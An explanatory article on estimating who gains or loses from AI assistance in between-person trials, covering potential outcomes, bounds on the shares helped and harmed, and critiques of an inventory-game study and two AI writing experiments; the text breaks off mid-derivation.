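# Estimating who benefits from AI assistance when each person is observed under only one condition

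## Why one person's gain from AI assistance cannot be observed

To measure how AI assistance changes people's work, researchers usually give some participants an AI system, have the rest do the same task without it, and compare the results. Companies and governments use such trials to judge what a system will do for its users, including users with bad intentions. This is called a between-person design because each participant works under only one condition. It gives good evidence about how much the AI changes performance on average, but much weaker evidence about who gains and who loses, because no participant's own gain or loss is observed.

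### Two results for each person, one of them missing

Statisticians reason about this problem with potential outcomes. For a given person and task, Y(0) is the result the person would get without AI, and Y(1) is the result the same person would get with it. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If it is positive the AI helps that person, and if it is negative the AI does harm. A trial reveals one of the two results and never the other. With invented test scores for six people, the experimenter's records look like this:

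| Person | Score without AI, Y(0) | Score with AI, Y(1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62 | ? | ? |
| Ben | ? | 71 | ? |
| Chloe | ? | 55 | ? |
| David | 48 | ? | ? |
| Emre | 80 | ? | ? |
| Farah | ? | 84 | ? |

Each person has two possible scores, one with AI assistance and one without, and we observe only one of them. A bigger trial adds more people, but each of them is also missing a score. *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section, states that at least 50% of the needed information is missing.

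A table showing each person's outcome under both conditions has to be invented, because each person is observed under only one. *Need for individual causal effects*, from the same textbook, gives such a table for eight patients who could have either a standard operation or a new one. The new operation lengthens three patients' lives by one or two years and shortens the other five patients' lives by three to six years, for an average effect of minus two years. A trial could find this average but could not identify the three patients who would live longer with the new operation.

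The idea comes from a 1923 paper in Polish by Jerzy Splawa-Neyman, later known as Jerzy Neyman, about field trials of crop varieties. The English translation, Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, has a table of unknown potential yields, one for each variety on each plot, although a plot can grow only one variety at a time. To calculate the uncertainty in a comparison of two varieties, Neyman needed the correlation between their yields on the same plot, which measures how far the plots that suit one variety also suit the other. Nobody can estimate this correlation directly, so he advised assuming it was perfect and accepting that the margin of error might be too wide.

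The statistician Donald Rubin extended the approach to causal questions in general, starting with a 1974 paper. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, built on Rubin's work and used the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, and so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland emphasized the word "observe". People can still know something about an effect they cannot observe if they are willing to make assumptions.

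### Holland's two ways out

Holland's "scientific solution" is to assume that occasions, or units, are interchangeable. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure of the switch's effect because they assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark (temporal stability) and that having been dark a moment ago does not change how the lamp responds now (causal transience). A laboratory scientist may instead prepare two specimens so carefully that they count as identical, treat one of them and take the difference between them as the effect (unit homogeneity). According to Holland, no test can prove any of these assumptions, though careful work can make them believable.

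These assumptions are hard to believe for people doing skilled tasks. A programmer who has already fixed a bug alone cannot then tackle it with an AI as if seeing it for the first time. Within-person designs, in which each person works under both conditions on different tasks or at different times, rely on a weaker version of the same assumption. Matching programmers with equal training does not solve the problem either, since they can still differ considerably in how they use an AI.

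The other way out, the statistical solution, gives up on the individual and settles for the average effect, the mean of the individual effects in a population. It works because of a piece of arithmetic. The mean of a set of differences equals the difference between the means:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Calculating each person's gain and then averaging the gains would require both results for every person. But the average gain also equals the average result with AI minus the average result without it, and different people can supply those two averages. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, each group's mean estimates what the whole population would average under that condition. The difference between the two means therefore estimates the average gain, even though one result is missing for every person.

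Holland warned that if effects vary a lot from unit to unit, the average effect may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully the trial measures that average. Neyman had been less troubled by such variation. In a 1935 dispute, R. A. Fisher wanted to test whether a treatment had no effect on any plot at all, and Neyman replied that as long as the average yields were equal, effects on single plots seemed "uninteresting and academic". Neyman's view is sensible for a farmer who harvests the whole field, but it is harder to accept when the units are people.

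### What even the average requires

The subtraction gives the right answer only if four conditions hold: access to the AI is assigned at random, participants do not influence one another, "with AI" means the same thing throughout, and people do not drop out selectively. Two publications describe why these conditions are hard to meet in AI trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines and a catalogue of threats. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, which had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants (median 110).

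The eight patients show how a comparison can mislead without random assignment. Suppose a perfect doctor knew the full table and gave each patient the better operation. The three who got the new operation would live another 11 years on average, and the five who got the old one would live another 5.4. The new operation would seem to add 5.6 years, although giving it to everyone would shorten lives by two years on average. Letting people choose whether to use AI can distort a comparison in the same way if those who expect to gain are the ones who take it up. Early adopters may also be more skilled or motivated to begin with.

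In offices and classrooms, participants can influence each other when someone with the AI passes its output to someone without it. People in the control group may also use AI on their own. One of the practitioners contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who are not given the drug probably cannot get it. The interviewees' remedies include restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. The guidelines recommend tracking actual use and, for the main analysis, comparing people by the group to which they were randomly assigned. This keeps the comparison fair, but it measures the effect of being offered the AI, including on people who ignored it, rather than the effect of using it.

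The third requirement is harder to meet with AI than with a pill, because developers change their models while studies are running. One practitioner saw nominally the same model begin to refuse more requests, and said that a three-month study across such an update would compare "apples and oranges". Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison between groups may still be valid, but the trial then measures the effect of a system that changed during the study. If different participants get different versions, the comparison becomes unreliable. The meaning of "without AI" also changes as ordinary software gains features that people would once have called AI. The result with AI also depends on how well a person can use it. Another interviewee expected a complete novice to benefit little now and perhaps a good deal after six months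 of learning.

Selective dropout can reverse a result. Take an AI group of 50 in which 30 succeed, and a control group of 50 in which 25 would succeed, so that the true gain is 10 percentage points. If ten of the people failing in the control group give up and leave, the success rate among those who remain is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, and the AI seems to do slight harm. (The guidelines' own example of dropout has the strugglers leaving the control group and says that this inflates the apparent effect of AI. The arithmetic runs the other way.)

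### One hundred people and a gain of ten points

Now suppose that everything has gone well. The trial is large, nobody cheated, nobody left, and it has established that out of every 100 people, 50 would succeed at a task alone and 60 would succeed with AI. The average gain is 10 points. It is tempting to read this as ten people helped and nobody harmed, but the same two numbers fit very different populations:

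| Number of people who would | Least harm | In between | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeed either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| succeed only without AI (harmed) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| succeed only with AI (helped) | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| fail either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |

In every column, 50 people succeed alone and 60 succeed with AI. In the first, AI turns failure into success for ten people and changes nothing for everyone else. In the last, it changes the result for nine people in ten, including 40 who would succeed alone but fail with AI. A trial that observed each person under only one condition would produce the same figures in all three cases.

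At most 40 people can be harmed, because a harmed person fails with AI and only 40 people do. At least 10 must be helped, because 60 people succeed with AI and at most 50 of them would have succeeded alone. At most 50 can be helped, because only 50 would fail alone. The share harmed (the fraction of people with a negative individual effect) is therefore between 0 and 40%, and the share helped is between 10% and 50%.

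The same reasoning works for any pair of success rates. Write p0 for the share who would succeed alone, p1 for the share who would succeed with AI, and t for the share who would succeed either way. Everything else in the two-by-two table then follows by subtraction:

| | Succeeds with AI | Fails with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | t | p0 − t | p0 |
| Fails alone | p1 − t | 1 − p0 − p1 + t | 1 − p0 |
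| Total | p1 | 1 − p1 | 1 |

The trial supplies the totals in the margins. Each condition's totals, taken by themselves, are its marginal distribution. The four inner cells are the joint distribution, which pairs each person's result without AI with the same person's result with it, and the trial leaves them open. All that is certain about them is that no cell can be negative. This keeps t between max(0, p0 + p1 − 1) and min(p0, p1), a range that *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) gives under its usual name, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The share harmed is p0 − t. Putting in the largest possible t gives its lowest value, and the smallest possible t gives its highest:

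max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

The share helped minus the share harmed equals the average effect, p1 − p0, and the share helped lies between max(0, p1 − p0) and min(p1, 1 − p0). These bounds are sharp, meaning they can't be narrowed without another kind of data or a further assumption. Graded outcomes such as test scores need a different formula.

Sharp bounds can still be unhelpful. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, show that the lower limit on harm is zero whenever the average effect is positive, which is when people are likely to recommend the treatment. They also show that the upper limit requires an extreme population in which either nobody succeeds both ways or nobody fails both ways. In the example, 40% harmed would mean that none of the hundred people would fail the task both with and without AI, which is hard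 to believe of most tasks.

One proposal is to assume limits on the correlation between the two potential outcomes, which Neyman could not estimate in 1923. If people who would succeed alone are at least as likely as others to succeed with AI, the correlation is zero or more, and the share harmed is at most p0 × (1 − p1). In the example, this cuts the maximum from 40% to 20%. The assumption is often reasonable because skill tends to help people in both conditions, but it cannot be tested with the trial's data. Assuming an upper limit on the correlation can also raise the minimum share harmed. If the correlation were no higher than 0.4, at least 10% of people in the example would be harmed, even though the AI helps on average.

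### Why more participants do not narrow the interval

A larger sample reduces uncertainty about the two success rates but not about the share of people harmed. With 100 people in each group, a trial estimates each success rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, and with 10,000 in each, to within about one point. Even if a trial of unlimited size fixed p0 at exactly 50% and p1 at exactly 60%, the share harmed could still be anywhere from 0 to 40%, because each new participant adds data only to the margins of the two-by-two table, not to its inner cells. Randomization makes the two groups comparable, but it provides no information about how one person's two results are related.

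A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions would determine it exactly, given enough participants. A randomized trial identifies the average effect. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that it does not identify the share of people harmed, except in the degenerate case where, among people with the same measured traits, everyone gets the same result in at least one of the conditions. In the paper's example, a website test, half of the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked on the old version and lost every user who would have.

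The gap between the upper and lower limits on the share of people harmed equals the smallest of four numbers: the success and failure rates without AI, and the success and failure rates with it. The limits are therefore close together when nearly everyone succeeds, or nearly everyone fails, in either condition. If 98% of people succeed with AI, at most 2% can be harmed, however each person's outcomes with and without AI are paired. The gap is widest when about half of people succeed in each condition.

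### Group averages

Measuring people's traits can narrow the interval even when a larger sample cannot. Suppose the hundred people are 50 experienced workers and 50 novices. Of the experienced workers, 80% would succeed alone and 70% with AI; of the novices, 20% would succeed alone and 50% with AI. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%. Applying the limits within each group puts the share harmed between 10% and 30% for experienced workers and between 0 and 20% for novices. The share harmed among all hundred people is then between 5% and 25%, compared with 0 to 40% without the grouping. The AI must therefore harm some people, which could not be concluded from the overall rates.

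The figures of minus 10 points for the experienced and plus 30 for the novices are group-average effects, meaning average effects among people who share measured traits. They are more informative than one overall average, but they require larger samples. The 2026 guidelines estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to detect the effect itself, which is hard to achieve in a field where the median study in the practitioner interviews had 110 participants.

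The average effect among novices is 30 points, but no individual novice has an effect of that size. On a task that a person either passes or fails, AI assistance turns a novice's failure into success, turns success into failure, or changes nothing, and it may harm as many as one in five. Wu and colleagues give an example with two groups of patients. In one, a drug helps 80% and harms 20%; in the other, it helps 60% and harms nobody. The average effect is 60 points in both groups, so a doctor who saw only that figure would treat them alike.

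Imai (2026), in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, splits the error in using a group average to predict one person's effect into two parts. The first is the error in estimating the group average, which shrinks as the trial grows. The second is the variation in effects among people in the group, which a larger trial does not reduce. Recording more traits may reduce this variation if those traits predict who benefits. Researchers cannot measure the remaining variation from the trial because doing so would require each person's outcomes under both conditions.

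## The smallest share of players who benefited in an inventory game

When a task can only end in success or failure, the success rates with and without AI limit the share of people the AI can have helped. Most work produces graded results, such as profits or marks, so researchers can use the full distribution of scores in each condition. Baek, Fu, Ma and Peng (2026) did this with a classroom game about managing stock. They counted a player as benefiting only if the player scored higher with the AI than either the player or the AI would have scored alone. They then calculated the smallest share of players who could have met this standard, given the observed scores.

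### The game and the average result

Each player managed the stock of one fashion product. In every period, the player saw recent demand, current stock and incoming orders, then decided how many units to order. Each unit sold earned a profit, and each unit left over cost money to hold. The score was the player's total profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without holding leftovers, with losses counted as zero. A player who earned $300 out of a possible $400 would score 0.75.

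The researchers prepared three games. Orders arrived immediately in a swimwear game and one period later in a blazer game. In a trousers game, each order had a 25% chance of never arriving. Everyone who played a given game faced the same demand and the same deliveries, so differences in score came from their ordering decisions.

There were also three ways of playing:

- **With an algorithm.** The player saw an order quantity recommended by a standard formula and made the decision.
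- **With the algorithm and an LLM.** The player also saw a recommendation and a written rationale from an agent built on a large language model (LLM), which had itself seen the formula's recommendation.
- **As a supervisor.** The LLM agent placed the orders, and every four periods the player could give it written guidance.

The formula sets a stock target by scaling up average past demand to cover the delivery time, then adding a safety margin that grows with the cost of missing a sale relative to the cost of holding a leftover unit. The recommended order is the target minus the stock on hand or on its way, up to a cap. The formula assumes steady demand and does not account for orders that never arrive.

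Each of the 69 participants played the three games once, in a different way each time, with games and ways of playing paired at random. Some did not finish, which left 187 of a possible 207 results, or about 21 for each combination of game and way of playing. Participation was voluntary, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

On average, players scored 0.068 higher with the LLM's advice than with the algorithm alone (standard error 0.019), and 0.072 higher than as supervisors. The researchers also ran the LLM agent without a human 100 times on each game, and players with the LLM's advice outscored it.

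### Why a good average team may contain nobody who beats both

Baek and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean how much better a person and an AI perform together than the better of the two performs alone. It can be calculated for a population or for an individual, and the two calculations can give different results.

Suppose that the LLM alone scores 50 points out of 100 and that five people without it would score 30, 40, 55, 60 and 70, an average of 51. When given the LLM, the two weakest players copy its orders and score 50, while the other three ignore it and keep their unaided scores. The average rises to 57. Population complementarity is the average team score minus the higher of the LLM's score and the average unaided score, so it is 57 − 51 = 6. Yet no player does better than both the LLM and their own unaided score, so the whole advantage comes from different people relying on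 different sources.

Individual complementarity is *b* − *a*, where *b* is a person's score with the LLM and *a* is the higher of that person's score without the LLM and the LLM's score alone. It is zero for all five players above. It is a stricter measure than the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), because *a* is never lower than Y(0). Anyone with positive individual complementarity therefore also has a positive individual effect.

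The researchers can't observe *b* − *a* for any player, but they can again estimate its average from two separate groups. They estimate the average of *b* from the players who had the LLM's advice. For *a*, they take the scores of the players who had only the algorithm, replace every score below the LLM's with the LLM's score, and average the results.

In the experiment, population complementarity was 0.050, a gain of about 10% over the better of the two averages, but average individual complementarity was only 0.019. About three fifths of the apparent advantage would therefore have been available without real collaboration, if each player had simply received the better of the two separate scores. The evidence is strong for the population figure (p = 0.0001) but weaker for the individual average (p = 0.064).

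### A lower limit on the share who gain

A positive average could come from a few large gains or many small ones. To find out how many people must have gained, Baek and colleagues compare the two marginal distributions. Write F_a(t) for the share of people whose *a* is at most t, and F_b(t) for the share whose *b* is at most t. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any amount δ of zero or more:

share gaining more than δ ≥ the largest value, over all t, of F_a(t) − F_b(t + δ)

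The proof uses a threshold t, which can be any number. A person whose *a* is at most t and whose *b* is above t + δ has gained more than δ. The share who meet the first condition is F_a(t), and the share who meet the second is 1 − F_b(t + δ). Two groups whose shares add up to more than 100% must overlap by at least the excess, so at least F_a(t) − F_b(t + δ) of the population meets both conditions. This is true at every threshold, so the largest of these values is also a valid minimum for the share who gained more than δ.

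To see it work, keep the five people above as the group without the LLM. Their values of *a* are 50, 50, 55, 60 and 70. Suppose that five other people, who play with the LLM, score 50, 58, 62, 66 and 74, and that each group represents the whole population exactly. For δ = 0, only thresholds where F_a rises need checking:

| Threshold t | Share with *a* at most t | Share with *b* at most t | Gap |
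|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 55 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 60 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 70 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

At least 40% of people must therefore do better with the LLM than with either alternative. At a threshold of 55, for example, 60% of people have an *a* of 55 or less and 80% have a *b* above 55, so at least 40% belong to both groups. The same method shows that at least 20% gain more than five points. For pass-or-fail results, the formula gives the same minimum as the two-by-two table.

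The limit is sharp, because some joint distribution with the same two margins has exactly that share of people gaining. In this distribution, the fraction ε of people with the lowest *a* get the highest values of *b*, where ε is the largest gap. Everyone else is paired in order, lowest *a* with lowest *b*. None of them gains more than δ, because the gap never exceeds ε. In the example, the two people with an *a* of 50 get team scores of 66 and 74, and the other three all lose.

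### The upper limit and the problem of tied scores

Baek and colleagues report the minimum share who gain. The same two distributions also give a maximum, by the same kind of argument. A person whose *b* is at most t + δ and whose *a* is at least t cannot have gained more than δ. At least F_b(t + δ) minus the share with *a* below t must be in this position, so:

share gaining more than δ ≤ 1 − the largest value, over all t, of [F_b(t + δ) − share with *a* below t]

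In the example, one person in five scores 50 with the LLM, and nobody has an *a* below 50. That person cannot have gained, so at most 80% of people gain. Two ways of pairing the same ten scores reach the two limits:

| Better of own score and LLM's, *a* | Score with the LLM, *b*, if fewest gain | Score with the LLM, *b*, if most gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66 | 50 |
| 50 | 74 | 58 |
| 55 | 50 | 62 |
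| 60 | 58 | 66 |
| 70 | 62 | 74 |

The average gain is five points in both columns. In the first, two people gain a lot and three lose. In the second, four people gain between four and eight points and nobody loses. Someone deciding whether to give the LLM to all five would probably want to know which column is true, but they can't find out from a between-person design.

These limits are much older than research on AI assistance. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked what can be known about the sum of two random quantities when only their separate distributions are known. Makarov's *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables* (1981) gave exact limits. They also apply to a difference, because *b* − *a* is the sum of *b* and −*a*. According to Zhang and Richardson's *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2025), Williamson and Downs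 worked out the version for differences in 1990, and Fan and Park introduced it to the study of treatment effects in 2010.

Zhang and Richardson also found a mistake in how the later papers handled tied values. The upper limit above subtracts the share of people with *a* strictly below t, whereas the 1990 and 2010 formulas subtract the share at or below t. The results are the same when scores are spread smoothly, but the 1990 and 2010 formulas give an upper limit that is too high when many people have exactly the same score. In the five-person example, they would allow 100% of people to gain, although one person finishes with the LLM's own score and so cannot have beaten it.

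The older formula can give an upper limit well above the corrected one. In a hypothetical trial by Zhang and Richardson, results can be 0, 1 or 2. Without treatment, 30% of people get 0, 20% get 1 and 50% get 2. With treatment, the shares are 70%, 10% and 20%. Nobody who gets 0 with treatment can have gained from it, and only 30% get more than 0, so at most 30% gain. The older formula gives 60%. The correction doesn't change the lower limit on the share who gain, so it doesn't affect the figures that Baek and colleagues report. It would affect an upper limit calculated from their data, because every player who would do worse than the LLM has the same value of *a*.

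### Estimates for the three games

The estimates differ considerably from game to game:

| Game | Average individual complementarity | Estimated minimum share who beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 | 60.5% |
| Blazer | −0.012 | 30.2% |
| Trousers | 0.022 | 35.9% |

In the blazer game, at least 30% of players apparently gained, although the average effect was slightly negative. Both figures can be correct if the remaining players lost more in total than the gainers gained. Alternatively, the 30% may be partly or wholly due to chance.

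The theorem is about the true distributions in a population, but Baek and colleagues used the largest gap between two samples of about 21 players each. The gap between two samples is right on average at any threshold chosen in advance. The largest gap is too large on average, because picking it favors thresholds where chance pushed the samples apart in the favorable direction. If the LLM made no difference, the true gap would be zero at every threshold, but the samples would almost always show a positive gap somewhere. With 21 players in each group and no ties, the largest gap would average about 17 percentage points (the usual large-sample formula gives 19).

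A standard formula gives the approximate probability that two samples from the same continuous distribution will show a gap of D or more. With n people in one group and m in the other, it is:

exp(−2 × nm/(n + m) × D²)

With n and m both set to 21, the average group size, this comes to about 0.0005 for the swimwear game, 0.15 for the blazer game and 0.07 for the trousers game. These are rough calculations, not results from the paper. They suggest that the swimwear gap is real and that the blazer gap could easily be chance.

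Ties make the evidence somewhat stronger than these figures imply. No player's *a* can be below the LLM's score, so a favorable gap can appear only at that score or above it, which leaves fewer thresholds where one could arise by chance. The probability for the blazer game falls from 0.15 to about 0.10 if half the players would score below the LLM without its help, and to about 0.05 if 70% would. For the trousers game, the corresponding probabilities are about 0.04 and 0.02.

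With groups of this size, subtracting roughly 38 percentage points from the estimated minimum is enough to allow for chance about 95% of the time. This lowers the minimum from 60.5% to about 23% for the swimwear game, and to zero for the other two. The calculation is cautious because it ignores ties.

One version of the analysis combines the three games and puts the minimum at 20.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.7% to 32.9%. An interval made this way would almost always exclude zero, even if the true gap were zero. The researchers obtained it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the original data many times and recalculating the largest gap each time. The largest gap can never be negative and is nearly always positive. By the formula above, again ignoring ties, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 20.3 points between two groups of about 62 with a probability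 of around 0.08.

The combined figure is better understood as a share of plays than as the share of individuals who benefit, which is how Baek and colleagues interpret it. Their definition for the combined analysis averages each person's score over all three games, but each person played only one game with the LLM's advice and only one with the algorithm alone. The data therefore show the distribution of single-game scores, not of people's three-game averages. Analyzing each game separately avoids this problem.

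### Copying the LLM on a good run

Baek and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that weak players copy the LLM, strong players ignore it, and nobody adds anything. They see a positive minimum share of players who benefited as evidence against this. The argument would be sound if the LLM always got the same score on the same game, but its score varies, so they ran it 100 times on each game and used the average.

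Suppose the LLM scores 45 on half its runs and 55 on the other half, averaging 50. A weak player who copies it gets 45 or 55, depending on the run. The player's *a* is 50, so half of these copiers score five points above it and seem to beat both the LLM and their own unaided play. If 60% of players are copiers and the rest are strong players who ignore the LLM and all score above 55, the formula gives a minimum of 30%, even though the copiers add nothing to the LLM's answers and the others don't use them.

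How much this matters depends on how much the LLM's score varies between runs and how often players copied the LLM. The averages are less affected, because a copier's good and bad runs cancel out. The swimwear result is therefore more convincing, since its average is also clearly positive. The blazer result, with an average near zero and a minimum of 30%, is about what copying alone could produce.

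The players' orders give some separate evidence that people improved on the LLM's recommendations. Baek and colleagues compared the two and found that players often departed from the recommendation just after a jump in demand. In the blazer game, they ordered less than the LLM recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. In the later periods of the trousers game, they consistently ordered more. The formula kept counting lost orders as stock in transit and so recommended too little, and the LLM did not always correct for this. Players who acted as supervisors addressed the same error in written advice such as "ignore the in-transit inventory". These sensible corrections show how a person could beat both benchmarks, but the comparison averages over players, so it does not show how many did.

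### What counted as working without AI

The players who supplied the "human alone" scores saw the algorithm's recommendation in every period. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many companies already work that way. The results therefore concern the benefit of adding an LLM to an existing tool. They do not show how many people would do better with both tools than with neither. That share may well be higher if the algorithm's advice usually helps, but in the trousers game the advice was systematically wrong and could have lowered some players' scores.

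Most participants played one game with the algorithm alone and another with the LLM's advice, so the researchers observed them under both conditions. The researchers' comparison of average scores uses this by allowing for each participant's general skill. The limits on the share who gain ignore it and treat the two groups as if they contained different people.

Linking each person's results could narrow the limits, because it would show whether those who do well with the algorithm alone also tend to do well with the LLM. But the two results come from different games. A player who ranked near the top in swimwear with the algorithm might have ranked lower in trousers with the same algorithm, so a change of rank between the games could reflect the product as much as the LLM. Players may also have learned something from the LLM's explanations that improved their later play without it, which is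 known as carryover. To use the linked results, the researchers would have to make assumptions about both the product differences and carryover.

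## What a narrower spread of scores shows in a writing experiment

In a writing experiment from early 2023, every participant wrote a first piece without AI and then a second, for which a random half could use ChatGPT. The first piece showed who was strong and who was weak beforehand, which the inventory game could not do because its players had no common starting round. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) reported that ChatGPT made people faster, raised the quality of their work and reduced inequality between them. There is good evidence that people who began with low grades gained more on average, but much weaker evidence that grades as a whole became less spread out. The experiment does not show which individuals gained.

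### Two writing tasks

The 453 participants were college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Each task took 20 to 30 minutes, and participants received $10 plus a bonus of up to $14 for good work. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing which group the writer was in.

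Between the two tasks, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned how to use it. The other half, the control group, signed up for an unrelated text editor so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 80% of those offered it used it on the second task. Apparently, 10 to 20% of the control group used it too. The results therefore describe the effect of being offered ChatGPT, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it.

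On the second task, the control group averaged 27 minutes and a grade of 3.8, while the ChatGPT group averaged 17 minutes and a grade of 4.5. After adjusting for first-task grades, Noy and Zhang estimated that quality improved by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. People with low first grades gained one to two points. People with high first grades kept their grades and finished about ten minutes sooner, a benefit that grades do not measure.

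Most users submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. For many participants, the second grade therefore measured the chatbot's writing more than their own. This is an early result, and the model is now several generations old. The tasks also suited ChatGPT, as Noy and Zhang acknowledged, because they required clear, generic prose but not accurate facts or knowledge of a particular company.

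### Why weak writers improve even without AI

A low first grade partly reflects skill and partly bad luck, such as an awkward topic or a harsh grader. The correlation between two graders' marks for the same piece was only 0.44, so luck matters here. People with very low grades have usually had worse luck than average, and that luck need not repeat, so their next grade tends to be higher even without any help. People with very high grades tend to score lower the next time for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

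It makes simple before-and-after comparisons misleading, but the control group shows how large it is. In an earlier working paper, based on 444 participants, Noy and Zhang fitted a straight line to each group's grades. In the control group, each extra point on the first task went with an extra 0.49 points on the second. In the ChatGPT group, the figure was 0.25. Drawing lines with these slopes through the groups' average grades gives the following rough predictions, which are not figures from the paper:

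| First grade | Second grade without ChatGPT (change) | Second grade with ChatGPT (change) | Average effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.94 (+0.94) | 4.07 (+2.07) | +1.13 |
| 4 | 3.93 (−0.07) | 4.57 (+0.57) | +0.64 |
| 6 | 4.91 (−1.09) | 5.06 (−0.94) | +0.15 |

In the ChatGPT group, the weakest writers' grades rose by two points and the strongest writers' grades fell by almost a point. Nearly half of that rise would have happened without ChatGPT, and the fall would have been slightly larger without it. Someone who looked only at this group would wrongly attribute both changes entirely to ChatGPT.

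The comparison works because everyone did the first task before anyone got access to ChatGPT. The first grade is therefore a trait measured in advance, like age or occupation, and random assignment makes people with the same first grade comparable across the two groups. Luck on the first task affects both groups equally, so it cancels out. The gap between the two lines at any first grade is the average effect for people with that grade. The difference between the slopes shows that this effect shrank by 0.24 points for each additional point of first grade, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.41. In the published version, Noy and Zhang compared grades from the same grader and found slopes of 0.41 and 0.14.

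The maximum grade of 7 is unlikely to explain why strong writers gained less. Control participants who scored 6 on the first task averaged about 4.9 on the second, well below the maximum. Dropout is a more serious worry, since 11% of the ChatGPT group left the study compared with 6% of the control group, but Noy and Zhang report that their main results hold when they account for it.

An average gain of 1.13 points among writers with a first grade of 2 does not show how much any one of them gained.

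### A newer experiment on education gaps

The most recent comparable experiment used a newer model and compared people by education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in late 2025. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, studied a short report and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A random half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1.

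Without the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With it, the gap was 0.14, about a quarter as large. The more educated group improved by 0.83 standard deviations and the less educated group by 1.24. Regression to the mean cannot produce this smaller gap, because the researchers grouped people by education and not by an earlier score.

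Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations, but they were again behind more educated participants who had also used it, by 0.20. One weakness of the experiment is that about a third of those who started did not finish, though dropout rates were similar in both groups. Another is that a second language model graded the replies, and two economics students checked a tenth of them.

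AI sometimes widens gaps instead of narrowing them. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI. Average revenues and profits did not change significantly, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly lost. They also cite an analysis of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers. Differences in skill matter less when a chatbot can write the whole answer than when people must judge its advice and put it into practice.

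### Percentiles do not follow people

Many experiments have no first task, and their authors look for unequal effects by comparing the two groups' distributions of scores. The tenth percentile is the score that 10% of a group fall below. If it is 40 without AI and 48 with it, the difference of 8 is the quantile effect at the tenth percentile. In general, writing q0(τ) for the score that a share τ of people fall below without AI, and q1(τ) for the same thing with AI:

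quantile effect at τ = q1(τ) − q0(τ)

A randomized trial identifies this difference, because each group supplies one of the two percentiles. The difference is the effect on the tenth percentile of scores. To read it as the effect on the people at that percentile, a researcher must assume rank preservation, which means that everyone keeps the same place in the order with AI as without it. Otherwise, the people near the tenth percentile with AI may not be the ones who would be there without it. Djebbari and Smith (2008), in *Heterogeneous impacts in PROGRESA*, a study of a Mexican cash-transfer program, distinguish the two as effects "on" quantiles and effects "at" quantiles.

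Here are five invented people whose ranks might or might not be preserved:

| Person | Score without AI | Score with AI, ranks preserved (effect) | Score with AI, ranks reshuffled (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 40 | 48 (+8) | 66 (+26) |
| Hugo | 50 | 57 (+7) | 48 (−2) |
| Ines | 60 | 66 (+6) | 84 (+24) |
| Jamal | 70 | 75 (+5) | 57 (−13) |
| Kira | 80 | 84 (+4) | 75 (−5) |

Both cases have the same five scores with AI, so a between-person experiment could not distinguish them. The quantile effects are also identical, falling steadily from 8 points at the bottom to 4 at the top. If ranks are preserved, everyone gains and the weakest gain most, but if ranks are reshuffled, three of the five lose, including Hugo, the second weakest.

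The average effect is 6 points whether ranks are preserved or reshuffled, but the median effect is 6 points if they are preserved and −2 if they are reshuffled. The difference between the two groups' medians is 6 points in both cases, so it does not show the effect on a typical person.

### How much individual effects must vary

The spread of scores does set limits on how much effects differ from person to person. Let σ0 be the standard deviation of scores without AI, σ1 the standard deviation with AI, and ρ the correlation between each person's two scores. The rule for the variance of a difference gives:

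variance of individual effects = σ0² + σ1² − 2ρσ0σ1

A trial supplies σ0 and σ1 but not ρ, which is the correlation that Neyman could not estimate for his field plots. It must lie between −1 and 1. Setting ρ to 1 turns the right-hand side into (σ1 − σ0)², and setting it to −1 gives (σ1 + σ0)². Taking square roots:

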